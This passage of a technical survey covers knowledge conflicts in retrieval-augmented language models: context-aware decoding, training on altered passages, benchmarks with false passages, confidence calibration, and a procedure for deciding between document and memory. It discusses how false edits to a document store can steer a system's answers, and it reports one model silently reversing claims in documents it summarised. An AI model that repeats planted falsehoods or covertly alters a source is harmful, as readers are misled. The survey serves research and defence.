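The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. The subtraction penalises tokens that the model would favour even without the passage. Here is an example with a = 0.5:

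| Answer | Score with passage | Score without passage | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 |
| New | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.0 = 2.25 |

The adjustment changes the top-scoring answer from the old one to the new one. If these were the only two possible answers, the new one's probability would rise from 38% to 68%. The passage alone had raised the new answer's score by 1.5 and lowered the old one's by 1.0, but the old, memorised answer still scored slightly higher. Any value of a above 0.2 would make the new answer win here.

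At every step, the program needs the scores of all tokens both with and without the passages, so the model has to compute each new token twice. The extra computation grows with the length of the answer. With 1,000 tokens of passages, a 50-token question and a 5-token answer, the run without the passages adds about 5% to the tokens processed. With a 500-token answer, it adds about 35%.

Shi and colleagues used a = 1 for conflicts. On Natural Questions with substituted answers, this raised exact match from 9.6% to 37.7% for LLaMA-30B and from 73.0% to 77.1% for the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5. The instruction-trained FLAN-T5 did much better with ordinary decoding than LLaMA did with the adjustment, but FLAN-T5 had also seen Natural Questions in training.

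Li and colleagues compared several remedies on the same kind of altered passages. The table shows exact-match scores against the passage's answer.

| Remedy | Gemma-2b | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Instruction to follow the passage | 40.9% | 39.6% | 33.4% |
| Context-aware decoding | 56.9% | 29.8% | 34.7% |
| PH3, heads chosen with 200 examples | 51.0% | 48.2% | 25.3% |
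| JuICE | 58.4% | 49.5% | 35.3% |

JuICE scored highest on all three models, but only by 0.6 to 1.5 points over the next best remedy, which was different for Llama2 than for the other two. Its average lead across all five tasks was larger, partly because it did very well at completing proverbs with an unexpected word, the task used to choose its attention heads. All three models are base models. The comparison also leaves out counterfactual demonstrations, which worked well on the much larger GPT-3 and are worth trying before changing the decoding.

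### When stronger decoding does harm

Context-aware decoding can replace a right answer with a wrong one when the model's memorised answer agrees with the passage. Suppose the question is who wrote Middlemarch, and the passage names George Eliot as the author and John Blackwood as the publisher. With the passage, the model gives Eliot a score of 4.0 and Blackwood 3.0. Without it, the scores are 4.5 and 1.0. At a = 0.5 the adjusted scores are 3.75 for Eliot and 4.0 for Blackwood, so the model answers Blackwood because the passage raised his score and not Eliot's. On Natural Questions with unaltered passages, FLAN-T5 lost 1.5 to 3 points with this method, though LLaMA-30B gained about ten.

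*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) lists two cases in which the adjustment can go wrong: the passage agrees with memory, or it is wrong or off-topic and memory is more reliable. It describes this family of methods with one formula:

adjusted probability ∝ (probability without passage)^(1 − τ) × (probability with passage)^τ

Ordinary decoding has τ = 1, and context-aware decoding has τ = 1 + a. Values between 0 and 1 give memory more weight than usual. A fixed τ suits only some questions, so newer methods adjust the strength during decoding. *CoCoA* (2025) argues that a fixed setting corrects too much when memory and the passage agree and too little when they differ only slightly. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) introduced an earlier method, COIECD, which strengthens the passage's influence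 only when it detects a conflict.

### Training on altered passages

Fine-tuning can teach a model the same behaviour as counterfactual demonstrations in the prompt. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. For every passage that contained the answer, they added a copy that replaced the answer with another name, and made that name the correct answer. The copies enlarged the training set by 25%. The table shows the memorization ratio on altered passages and exact match on the original ones, before and after adding the copies.

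| Questions | Memorization ratio | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| New, but with answers that occur in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| New, with answers that do not occur in training | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

The model lost 6.0 points on questions from its own training set, where recalling the answer had been a good strategy. (The published table gives the loss as 5.0, but the two scores differ by 6.0.) It gained 7.1 and 4.4 points on the two least familiar sets, which matter more for a system that will get new questions. The 7.1-point gain can't come mainly from giving up memorised answers, since the ratio there was already only 1.5%. The model probably became better at finding answers in passages, and some of the gain may come from more training examples.

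If every training passage contains the answer, a model may learn to take an answer from any passage, as GPT-3 did when its demonstrations contained only relevant updates. Knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT) therefore mixes relevant, conflicting, irrelevant and empty passages so that the model also learns when to answer from memory. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022), which introduced KAFT, checked whether the model had learned the false answers in the conflicting passages as facts, and found that it rarely gave them when asked without a passage. The passages labelled as relevant must be clean, because noisy ones taught models to ignore the context.

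Another kind of training uses fewer resources. It keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a soft prompt, a set of numerical vectors placed before the ordinary text. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains 20 such vectors and two small networks, which add 0.3% to the number of parameters. The networks give the model three estimates: whether the passage is on topic, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer without it. On Llama-3-8B, when 30% of the context was distracting text, exact match fell by 7.2 points with this method, 16.7 with KAFT and 18.4 with prompting. The paper also reports results for a "Llama-3-13B", but Meta did not release Llama 3 in that size, so the method needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

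Reinforcement learning already teaches models to search, and it could also teach them to update memorised answers. Training would reward the model for giving the passage's answer when the passage is relevant and the memorised answer when it is not. The training questions would need to include both cases, because rewarding only agreement with the passage would encourage the model to copy from any text.

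General training after the base stage has no consistent effect on updating. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it lowered the average probability of the memorised answer by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in the reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-trained versions of Ministral-3. The updating test is therefore worth repeating after every change of model, even within one family.

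### Comparing the remedies on the same passages

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques on 11 models, including GPT-4.1, with one passage per question. It tested COIECD and a related method, ACD, but not the original context-aware decoding. ACD gives the passage less weight when the passage seems to leave the model uncertain. A model scores a point for giving the passage's answer if the passage is relevant, or for keeping the answer it gave without a passage if the passage is irrelevant.

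The table shows scores on Natural Questions for the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The relevance check uses separate model calls to judge whether the passage is relevant and whether the answer follows the passage.

| Remedy | Base, conflicting | Base, irrelevant | Instruct, conflicting | Instruct, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 25.3% | 65.0% | 31.0% |
| Best of 12 prompts | 66.5% | 31.2% | 66.7% | 29.1% |
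| Fine-tuning, adapted from KAFT | 68.8% | 41.7% | 52.7% | 48.1% |
| PH3, favouring the passage | 63.6% | 25.3% | 64.4% | 26.9% |
| COIECD | 65.6% | 25.3% | 60.1% | 40.8% |
| ACD | 59.9% | 41.9% | 62.1% | 44.6% |
| Relevance check | not tested | not tested | 52.2% | 73.3% |

No remedy raised the conflicting score by more than 3.2 points. Faults in name-swapped passages limit how high this score can go. COIECD did not change the base model's scores, which suggests that the chosen settings left it inactive.

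The remedies looked far more effective on CounterFact, where each passage is a single false sentence. A better prompt raised the instruction-trained model's conflicting score from 25.9% to 98.6%, and PH3 raised it to 84.0%. But the starting prompt for CounterFact had no instructions or demonstrations, while the one for Natural Questions had both. Much of the apparent benefit of the more complicated remedies may therefore come from comparing them with a poor prompt.

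The relevance check, which filters out off-topic passages, can also discard passages that correct a memorised answer. On CounterFact, models often rejected a passage because it contradicted what they had memorised, despite instructions to ignore memory.

Only the third set, DRUID, uses naturally occurring evidence, collected to check claims from the internet. Fine-tuning lowered the instruction-trained Qwen model's score on DRUID's conflicting evidence from 57.1% to 13.2%. Many of these items require the model to answer that the evidence is insufficient, and fine-tuning may have taught it not to give that answer. PH3 raised the base model's score from 23.6% to 50.1%, still below the instruction-trained model's 57.1% with no remedy. DRUID has only about 17 irrelevant passages, too few for its scores on them to be reliable.

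CUB doesn't include facts that changed naturally over time, so it doesn't show which remedy works best when a true, recent document contradicts a model's outdated memory.

### When each remedy is worth its cost

| Remedy | Cost | When to consider it |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | Low | Always first |
| Relevance check | Several extra calls per question | The retriever often returns off-topic passages and few passages contradict memory |
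| Context-aware decoding | A second run for every token | A base model with reliable passages and short answers |
| Fine-tuning | A training run and suitable examples, then almost nothing per question | Many similar questions, a small base model and a test set from the same task |
| Switching off heads | A search for the right heads, then almost nothing per question | Prompting and decoding have failed and the prompts have a fixed format |

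Fine-tuning can make a smaller model good enough to use in place of a larger one. Averaged over all three kinds of passage from Natural Questions, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 62.4%, compared with 61.2% for the 32-billion-parameter version with no remedy. Fine-tuning an instruction-trained model is riskier. The same training lowered the average of the 7-billion-parameter instruction-trained model from 57.4% to 53.5%.

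The best choice also depends on how often each kind of passage occurs. Suppose the instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter model gets 1,000 questions, each with a passage. The passage supports the correct answer for 750, contradicts the model's memory for 50 and is irrelevant for 200. At the rates measured on Natural Questions, the model would respond as intended to about 666 with ordinary decoding alone, 693 with ACD, 668 with the relevance check and 570 after fine-tuning. ACD gains about 27 intended responses when passages are irrelevant but loses one or two when they contradict memory. If 500 passages contradicted memory, 400 supported the correct answer and 100 were irrelevant, ACD and ordinary decoding would each produce about 660 intended responses.

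## When the passage may be wrong: deciding which source should win

Most of the tests described so far count an answer as a success if it comes from the passage, even though researchers had usually falsified the passage. These tests measure a model's ability to update its answer, but not whether the update is justified. A system that passes all of them will also repeat any error in its documents, so its builder has to decide what the system should do when the passage and its memory disagree.

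### Three policies

A system can follow the document, keep the memorised answer when there is good reason to trust it, or report both answers and note that they conflict.

Following the document is right whenever the user wants to know what it states. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract, or for the symptoms recorded in a clinical note, doesn't want the model to correct the source. Following the document is also the best policy for events after the model's knowledge cutoff and for collections that a responsible owner keeps up to date.

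Models don't always report a document as written. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their main claim, which agreed with common knowledge or values in one version and conflicted with them in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised about 99% of the agreeing documents faithfully, but only 66.7% of the conflicting ones. On safety-related topics, most of its departures from the text were open refusals. One version of Tulu-3 70B reversed the claim without notice in 46.9% of cases on such topics, which is worse because it misleads the reader about the document. Asking Llama-3.1-70B to reason before summarising lowered its share of faithful summaries from 69.6% to 54.3%. Zahraei and colleagues accept a faithful summary with a separate disclaimer, which is a good format for any doubtful source.

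Keeping the memorised answer makes most sense when the fact is stable and widely documented and the passage comes from a source that anyone can edit. If one web page puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model's memorised answer rests on far more evidence than the page does. This works badly for office holders, prices and laws, because a model can memorise an outdated answer as firmly as a current one.

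Reporting the disagreement suits medical, legal and research questions, where an error can have serious consequences and a person will read the answer. It is less useful to a program that needs a single value. Readers may also start to ignore the warnings if every trivial difference triggers one.

### The same conflict in different tasks

Sun, Bai and Dredze tested how the effect of a conflict depends on the task. For each fact that a model had firmly memorised, they prepared four passages: one that agreed with the fact, one that contradicted it plausibly, one that contradicted it implausibly, and one that added an explanation to the plausible contradiction. In four tasks, the model had to copy out the sentence that answers the question, answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge alone, or combine both sources and give both answers if they differed. A fifth task supplied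 two contradictory passages.

The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model. The copying scores are F1 and the others are exact match.

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Use only the passage | 87.4% | 70.2% | 85.5% | 41.6% |
| Use only own knowledge | 76.7% | 25.7% | 4.1% | 48.4% |
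| Combine both | 84.3% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 6.8% |

Conflict did no harm when the model only had to copy a sentence. Someone who wants to know what a document states can therefore first ask for the relevant sentence, then extract the answer from it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had similar trouble. When told to use its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible contradictions than on agreeing passages. The plausible contradictions came from question sets that list several acceptable answers, so some of them may be true. The fall to 33.7% shows that GPT-5.2 didn't follow the instruction, but it may overstate how often the model's answers were false.

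Models were worst at reporting a disagreement. Qwen2.5-14B gave both answers, and no others, in only 2.1% of cases with a plausible contradiction. For GPT-5.2, Sun and colleagues report only F1 in the two-passage task, which was 59.7 with a plausible contradiction and 66.6 with an implausible one. GPT-5.2 therefore did no better than a model that always gave just one of the two right answers, which would have an F1 of 66.7 (precision 1, recall ½).

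It is safer to let the surrounding program detect the disagreement. The program can send the question to the model once without a passage and once with an instruction to use only the passage, then compare the two answers. This requires one more short call.

Stronger wording does not reliably help. Replacing "based only on" with "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" raised Mistral-7B's average score across the tasks from 46.5% to 49.5%, but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 44.5% to 30.8%. Repeating the passage helped models follow it, and when they were supposed to use their own knowledge, it did less harm than adding an explanation. But in the errors that remained, models favoured the repeated answer, which is a reason to remove duplicate search results.

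### Why one-sentence documents gave a different result

GPT-5.2's losses on the passage-only task seem to contradict Jeripity Venkata's 2026 finding that models almost always followed one-sentence documents. A second experiment in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) confirmed that finding. Eight models answered questions about very famous and very obscure subjects from a false document. They gave the document's answer 95% to 99% of the time and never gave the correct one.

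The two sets of tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

- **Wording.** The one-sentence documents repeated the wording of the question, as in "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." The longer passages sometimes need interpretation. In one example, the question asks for the most common occupation in Kodimunai, and the contradicting passage says only that many residents work in fields such as IT and medicine.
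- **Plausibility.** The false sentences usually named another real person or thing of the right type. Sun and colleagues made their implausible passages violate common knowledge or logic.
- **Answer format.** Sun and colleagues listed the memorised answer among four options and allowed more than one choice. A model that chose both answers to be safe would fail the passage-only task.
- **Strength of memory.** Their strict filter also kept only firmly memorised facts.

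No experiment has varied these one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Models probably adopt evidence most readily when it is stated plainly in the words of the question, whether it is true or false.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which source it used. In the second experiment, Jeripity Venkata compared the reasoning for the same question under two prompts. The reasoning was almost as similar when the final answers were opposite (a similarity score of 0.784) as when they were the same (0.817), while unrelated questions scored 0.140. In one case, Claude listed the same facts about the astronomer Tsutomu Seki under both prompts, but accepted a false occupation for him under one and rejected it under the other.

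### Models that grade other models

Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human graders on 50 answers to measure how much memory influences a model used as a judge. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when two graders always agree), was 0.90 between the human graders and 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few examples, but when GPT-4o disagreed with the humans, it tended to favour its own knowledge.

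In one example, the question was whether toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was yes. The passage recommended absurd remedies such as motor oil. The tested model answered yes and repeated the remedies, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. GPT-4o's safety training may have influenced this judgement as much as its memory did.

Sun and colleagues suspect that newer judges could be more biased, because GPT-5.2 had memorised answers more firmly, but they did not test it as a judge. In their final grading prompt, they instruct the judge not to check facts and to assume that the reference is correct. In a test of updating, it is safer to have a program match short answers and to use a judge only for those that match neither the old answer nor the new one. People should then check a sample of the judge's decisions.

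### Tests with false passages

Early benchmarks measured how often a false passage makes a model change a correct answer. *RECALL* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) offered two options per question, one true and one supported by an edited passage. On questions about historical events, Llama2-13B scored 96.6% with the original passage, 62.2% without a passage and 12.8% with the edited one. The edited passage changed 85% of the answers that had been correct without a passage.

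Many of those answers must have been guesses, since guessing between two options is right half the time. A model that knew 24.4% of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score 62.2%. About 61% of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses. Even if the passage overturned every lucky guess, it must also have overturned about 62% of the answers the model knew.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often models adopt a false answer from a passage and how often they reject a correct one. It changed the answers in real documents by varying amounts and tested six models on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. When the model's remembered answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the passage was right, both models kept their wrong answer about 4% of the time.

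Models accepted small changes more often than large ones. One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the source page gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page and 30 mg with it. When Wu and colleagues changed the figure on the page to 3 mg or 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg, but when they changed it to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg. A model's memory may therefore help it reject gross errors but not moderate ones, which a human reader is also more likely to overlook.

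*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares false passages with true ones that don't apply to the question. For example, if a question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the inapplicable passage correctly gives the figure for 2016, while the false passage gives that same figure for 2015. On questions that six open-weight models had answered correctly without a passage, the false passages led them to the wrong answer 75.4% of the time and the inapplicable ones 29.3%. Outdated documents are often inapplicable rather than false, since they are true of an earlier date.

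Adding a correct passage reduced these error rates to 21.0% and 0.9%. With one false and one correct passage, the models gave the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct one did. The passages followed the question in these prompts, so the first one was also the closest to it.

When asked directly whether a passage applied, the models identified only 62.4% of the inapplicable ones, and they still gave the wrong answer on 20.3% of those they had identified. Instructing the models to use only applicable passages roughly halved the errors caused by inapplicable ones, but mainly because the models declined to answer more often. The instruction also lowered accuracy when the correct passage was in the prompt.

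Letting a model decline to answer is not enough either. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models that were allowed to decline. When they were given a misleading passage and answered anyway, 59.6% of their answers repeated the false name in the passage, 36.2% were wrong in another way and 4.3% were correct.

Larger models can be easier to mislead than smaller ones. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), larger Qwen3 base models resisted misleading prompts less well, mainly because of the demonstrations in those prompts. Counterfactual demonstrations may therefore make a system easier to mislead as well as easier to update, so they are best used only with trustworthy collections.

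### Passages that don't answer the question

A retriever sometimes returns only irrelevant passages. Xie and colleagues gave models such passages with questions whose answers the models had firmly memorised, and allowed them to answer "uncertain". With one irrelevant passage, ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time, gave its memorised answer 9.8% of the time and took an answer from the passage 18.2% of the time. Llama2-7B took its answer from the irrelevant text 92.4% of the time. Irrelevant passages can stop a model from giving an answer it would otherwise have given, so a system should remove them before it builds the prompt.

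A passage can also be on topic without settling the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

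A program can check whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question, even if the program doesn't know the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one example in its prompt, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. But the check doesn't detect false information, because a false passage can also clearly answer the question.

Declining whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers. The strongest models that Joren and colleagues tested were right 35% to 62% of the time in such cases. They instead used a small separate model that combines the sufficiency check with the answering model's confidence to decide whether to answer. Among the answers given, the share that were correct rose by 2% to 10%. Fine-tuning Mistral on sufficiency labels could make it decline more often, but it also gave fewer correct answers.

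How confident a system should be before it answers depends on the cost of an error. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, and declining counts as zero, answering is worthwhile when the probability p of being right satisfies

p > c / (1 + c)

If an error is three times as bad as a correct answer is good, the system should answer only when its answer is more than 75% likely to be correct. This requires confidence scores that match actual accuracy, which the builder has to check on test questions.

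### Protecting the answers

Anyone who can write to the document store can change the system's answers without any access to the model, so the first precaution is to limit who can add or edit documents. The same records of sources and changes that help with honest mistakes also make it possible to undo deliberate false edits. Published tests mostly measure what happens after a false passage has reached the prompt.

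Wu and colleagues tried comparing the model's confidence in its answer with and without the passage. They ranked each confidence score against others of the same kind, because scores with a passage tend to be higher, and kept the answer with the higher rank. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. It now adopted about 21% of the false answers instead of 61%, but kept about 17% of its own wrong answers instead of 4%. (The published table gives rates half as large, apparently because it divides each kind of error by the total number of both kinds of case.)

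That trade is worthwhile only if false passages are common. The test gives equal weight to cases where memory is right and cases where the passage is right. If the passage were wrong in only 50 of 1,000 conflicts, then at GPT-4o's rates the method would prevent about 20 false answers from passages but cause the model to keep about 120 more wrong answers from memory. It reduces the total of these two errors only when the passage is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts.

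Retrieving more documents also helped. With five documents instead of one, GPT-4o adopted 38% of the false answers rather than 58%, and its use of correct passages fell only from 90% to 87%. Claude Opus adopted 24% of the false answers rather than 29%, but its use of correct passages fell from 90% to 78%. Comparing passages works only if their sources are independent, so ten pages that copy one press release should count as one source.

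Ye and colleagues trained soft prompts to address this problem. With these prompts, misleading passages overrode the model's correct memories 29.3 percentage points less often than with ordinary prompting. Passages also supplied knowledge the model lacked 21.4 points more often, so the model did not simply learn to ignore its documents. The soft prompts still need an independent test.

### A decision procedure

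1. Decide whether the user is asking about the document or about the world. If they want to know what the document states, report it with its source and put any doubts in a separate sentence. The remaining steps are for questions about the world.
2. Remove passages about the wrong subject, place or date, and check whether the rest are sufficient. If they aren't, search again. If that fails, decline, or give the memorised answer and label it as unsupported.
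3. Ask the model the same question several times without a passage, in separate calls. If it consistently gives the passage's answer, use that answer.
4. If the answers differ and the fact can change, follow the newest passage from a trusted source.
5. If the answers differ and the fact is stable, look for an independent second source and use the answer it supports.
6. If the conflict remains, report both answers with their sources. If an error would be costly and no trusted source supports either answer, decline.

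Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The retriever finds 30 mg in the hospital's drug reference and 45 mg on a public website. It also finds a page about a different condition, which the program removes. When asked five times without a passage, the model answers 20 mg each time.

The pharmacist wants the correct dose, and dosing advice can change, so the model's consistency matters little. The hospital maintains its drug reference and controls who can edit it. The system should therefore answer 30 mg, name the reference and its revision date, and mention that a website gives a different dose. It can leave out the 20 mg figure, which no document supports.

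If the retriever had found only the website, the system would have had only two figures, 20 mg from memory and 45 mg from the page. Both are wrong, so the system should give no figure and refer the pharmacist to the drug reference.

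## How consistent prompted behaviour is

A prompt that passes a test may work less well when users reword their questions, the developer swaps the examples or the subject changes. Si and colleagues studied updating as one part of reliability, along with unfamiliar inputs, social bias and confidence. Their results show how much code-davinci-002's behaviour depended on details of the prompt.

### Unfamiliar subjects and altered inputs

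To test GPT-3 on subjects its demonstrations didn't cover, Si and colleagues took demonstrations from six reading tests (the source sets) and questions from six others (the target sets). They reported an average F1 of 77.2 both with source demonstrations and with target demonstrations. The six individual scores with source demonstrations average 77.9, so one of the two reported averages is probably a misprint, but demonstrations from the same field as the questions clearly gave no overall advantage.

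Individual sets varied more. On RACE, a set of school exam questions, source demonstrations scored 69.0 and target demonstrations 65.4. On a set about relations between entities, target demonstrations scored higher, at 91.0 against 89.3. Each prompt had only eight examples, so differences of this size could come from which examples were drawn.

GPT-3 was less accurate on AdvGLUE, which contains versions of ordinary language tasks altered to cause errors. With 16 unaltered demonstrations, its average accuracy fell from 84.2% on the original tasks to 69.3% on the altered ones. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on the original tasks, fell from 91.7% to 51.7%.

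| Task | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 96.1% | 78.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 78.1% | 56.4% |
| The same question, other texts (RTE) | 83.4% | 87.7% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 79.8% | 57.4% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 83.5% | 66.7% |

Accuracy fell by more than 20 points on two tasks but rose on RTE, perhaps because the altered version of RTE contains a different selection of sentences.

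A model can also have a high average score and still do no better than guessing on one kind of input. HANS tests whether a model assumes that one sentence follows from another just because they share words. For example, "The judge behind the lawyer laughed" contains "the lawyer laughed" but does not imply it. GPT-3 scored 75.3% on HANS, close to its 77.6% on ordinary questions of this type. But on pairs like this example, where the second sentence is a continuous stretch of the first and does not follow from it, its accuracy was 53.7%, about what guessing would give. On another group of misleading pairs, it was 42.2%.

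The same approach did not work equally well on different models. On PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, code-davinci-002 scored 73.7% with 16 demonstrations, while text-davinci-001 scored only 42.4%. More demonstrations did not always improve the score, since code-davinci-002 reached 80.5% with four.

### What else a model picks up from demonstrations

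WinoBias tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes about occupations when it works out whom a pronoun refers to. In some of its sentences, grammar alone settles the answer. The others are grammatically ambiguous and require knowledge of the world, and the table shows GPT-3's accuracy on these.

| Sixteen demonstrations | Stereotypical sentences | Counter-stereotypical sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
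| Balanced and shuffled | 89.2% | 81.1% | 8.1 points |
| Ambiguous, all stereotypical | 93.4% | 42.4% | 51.0 points |
| Ambiguous, all counter-stereotypical | 50.8% | 80.8% | −30.0 points |
| Settled by grammar, all stereotypical | 87.6% | 59.5% | 28.1 points |

The choice of examples affected the gap more than their order did. Changing the order moved the gap from 8.1 points to at most 21.0. The gap was largest when the counter-stereotypical examples came last, but it should have narrowed if GPT-3 had simply imitated the most recent examples.

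A model can also learn something other than what the examples seem to teach, as the BBQ experiment on social stereotypes shows. When given eight ambiguous examples that all answered "unknown", GPT-3 got 99.9% of the ambiguous questions right but only 13.2% of the clear ones. The gap was smaller with the added instruction described earlier, at 96.6% and 51.5%.

Si and colleagues also prompted GPT-3 with ambiguous examples whose answers all went against the stereotype. It still favoured stereotyped answers, with a bias score of 23.6, almost the same as the 24.7 after stereotyped examples. A score of zero means no preference, and 100 means that the model always follows the stereotype when it names someone. GPT-3 had apparently learned to name a person when the evidence was missing, and chose which person based on its own associations.

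The effect also spread to subjects outside the demonstrations. The bias score was 85.2 for disability and 75.0 for physical appearance, neither of which appeared in the stereotyped examples. It was −0.2 for nationality, although some of the examples were about nationality. Testing a prompt only on the subject of its demonstrations could therefore miss its worst effects. A prompt for updating answers needs separate tests on office holders, dates and prices, even if all its demonstrations are about authors.

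### Two ways to compute confidence

If a prompt works only some of the time, it helps to know which answers to trust. Si and colleagues computed GPT-3's confidence in its answers in two ways.

The first is **length-normalised probability**. It multiplies the probabilities of the N tokens in an answer and takes the Nth root, so that answers don't score lower just for being long. Suppose a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.9 and then "III" a probability of 0.4. The product is 0.36, and its square root is 0.6, or a confidence of 60%.

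The second is **agreement among samples**. The model answers the same question ten times, choosing tokens partly at random. If it answers "Charles III" seven times, "Elizabeth II" twice and "William" once, the final answer is "Charles III" with 70% confidence.

Confidence is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence, often ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

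ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is now the total number of answers. Suppose 100 answers fall into two groups. The first has 60 answers with an average confidence of 90%, and 80% of them are right. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 65%, and 50% of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 percentage points.

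| Question set, closed-book | Accuracy | ECE, probability | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.5% | 18.9 | 14.3 |
| TriviaQA | 73.8% | 3.8 | 11.9 |
| HotpotQA | 29.8% | 25.0 | 20.7 |

Neither confidence measure was always better. Most of the calibration error came from overconfidence, and adding demonstrations did not reliably reduce the error. On Natural Questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) for the probability measure was 11.7 with two demonstrations, 24.4 with eight and 13.4 with 64.

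A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 40% of the time and assigns 40% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users choose which answers to check. Selective answering tests this separation directly: it ranks answers by confidence and keeps only the highest-ranked ones.

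| Share of questions answered | Natural Questions, probability | Natural Questions, agreement | TriviaQA, probability | HotpotQA, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40.5% | 40.2% | 73.8% | 29.8% |
| Most confident half | 58.8% | 62.0% | 88.5% | 47.6% |
| Most confident tenth | 83.1% | 77.0% | 95.4% | 68.1% |

Given 1,000 Natural Questions items, a system that kept only the half of GPT-3's answers with the highest probability would give 294 right answers and 206 wrong ones. It would pass the other 500 questions to a person, although GPT-3 had answered about 111 of them correctly. Agreement between samples did worse than probability for the most confident tenth, probably because ten samples allow only ten levels of confidence, so every question with ten identical answers ties for first place.

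### Confidence when a passage conflicts with memory

Those results are all closed-book and may not carry over to prompts with passages. In earlier tests of T5 models, confidence often did not fall when the evidence was altered. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the confidence that two 8-billion-parameter models stated in words. They gave the models one correct passage, then added two that supported false answers. The models' average stated confidence barely changed, but their calibration error rose by a reported 31.6% and 35.1%, which may be relative increases or percentage points.

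With three passages from an ordinary retriever in the prompt, average ECE for four small models was also high, ranging from 41 to 58 points. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only 55% to 68% of the time (chance is 50%). *NOVA* also found that adding irrelevant passages to a correct one made models more confident. By contrast, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models were usually under-confident when one passage helped, and that calibration got worse when none did. A confidence threshold chosen for one mixture of passages may therefore be wrong for another.

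Samples can all agree on a wrong answer. If a passage in the prompt clearly states something false, the model may repeat it in all ten samples, which shows only that it follows the passage consistently. Samples taken without the passage show how firmly the model has memorised its answer, but all ten can give the same outdated answer.

It still helps to record separately what the model knows. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) put false facts in the prompt for questions that two models could answer correctly on their own. Although the models were free to use their own knowledge, Qwen3.5-35B answered only 8.2% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B 12.0%. Pham Van and Tran then had each model first write notes on which facts it could confirm, correct or add. They repeated this six times and used how often each note came up to help estimate whether it was true. With the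 notes in the prompt, Qwen3.5-35B answered 67.0% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B 32.2%.

Rewording the question may give a better estimate than repeating it. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) compared several kinds of confidence in factual answers and found that agreement across paraphrases was the best calibrated. Confidence from token probabilities was consistently too high. Paraphrases can reveal answers that depend on one wording, which ten samples of the same wording would miss.

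### The world-capitals experiment on 31 models

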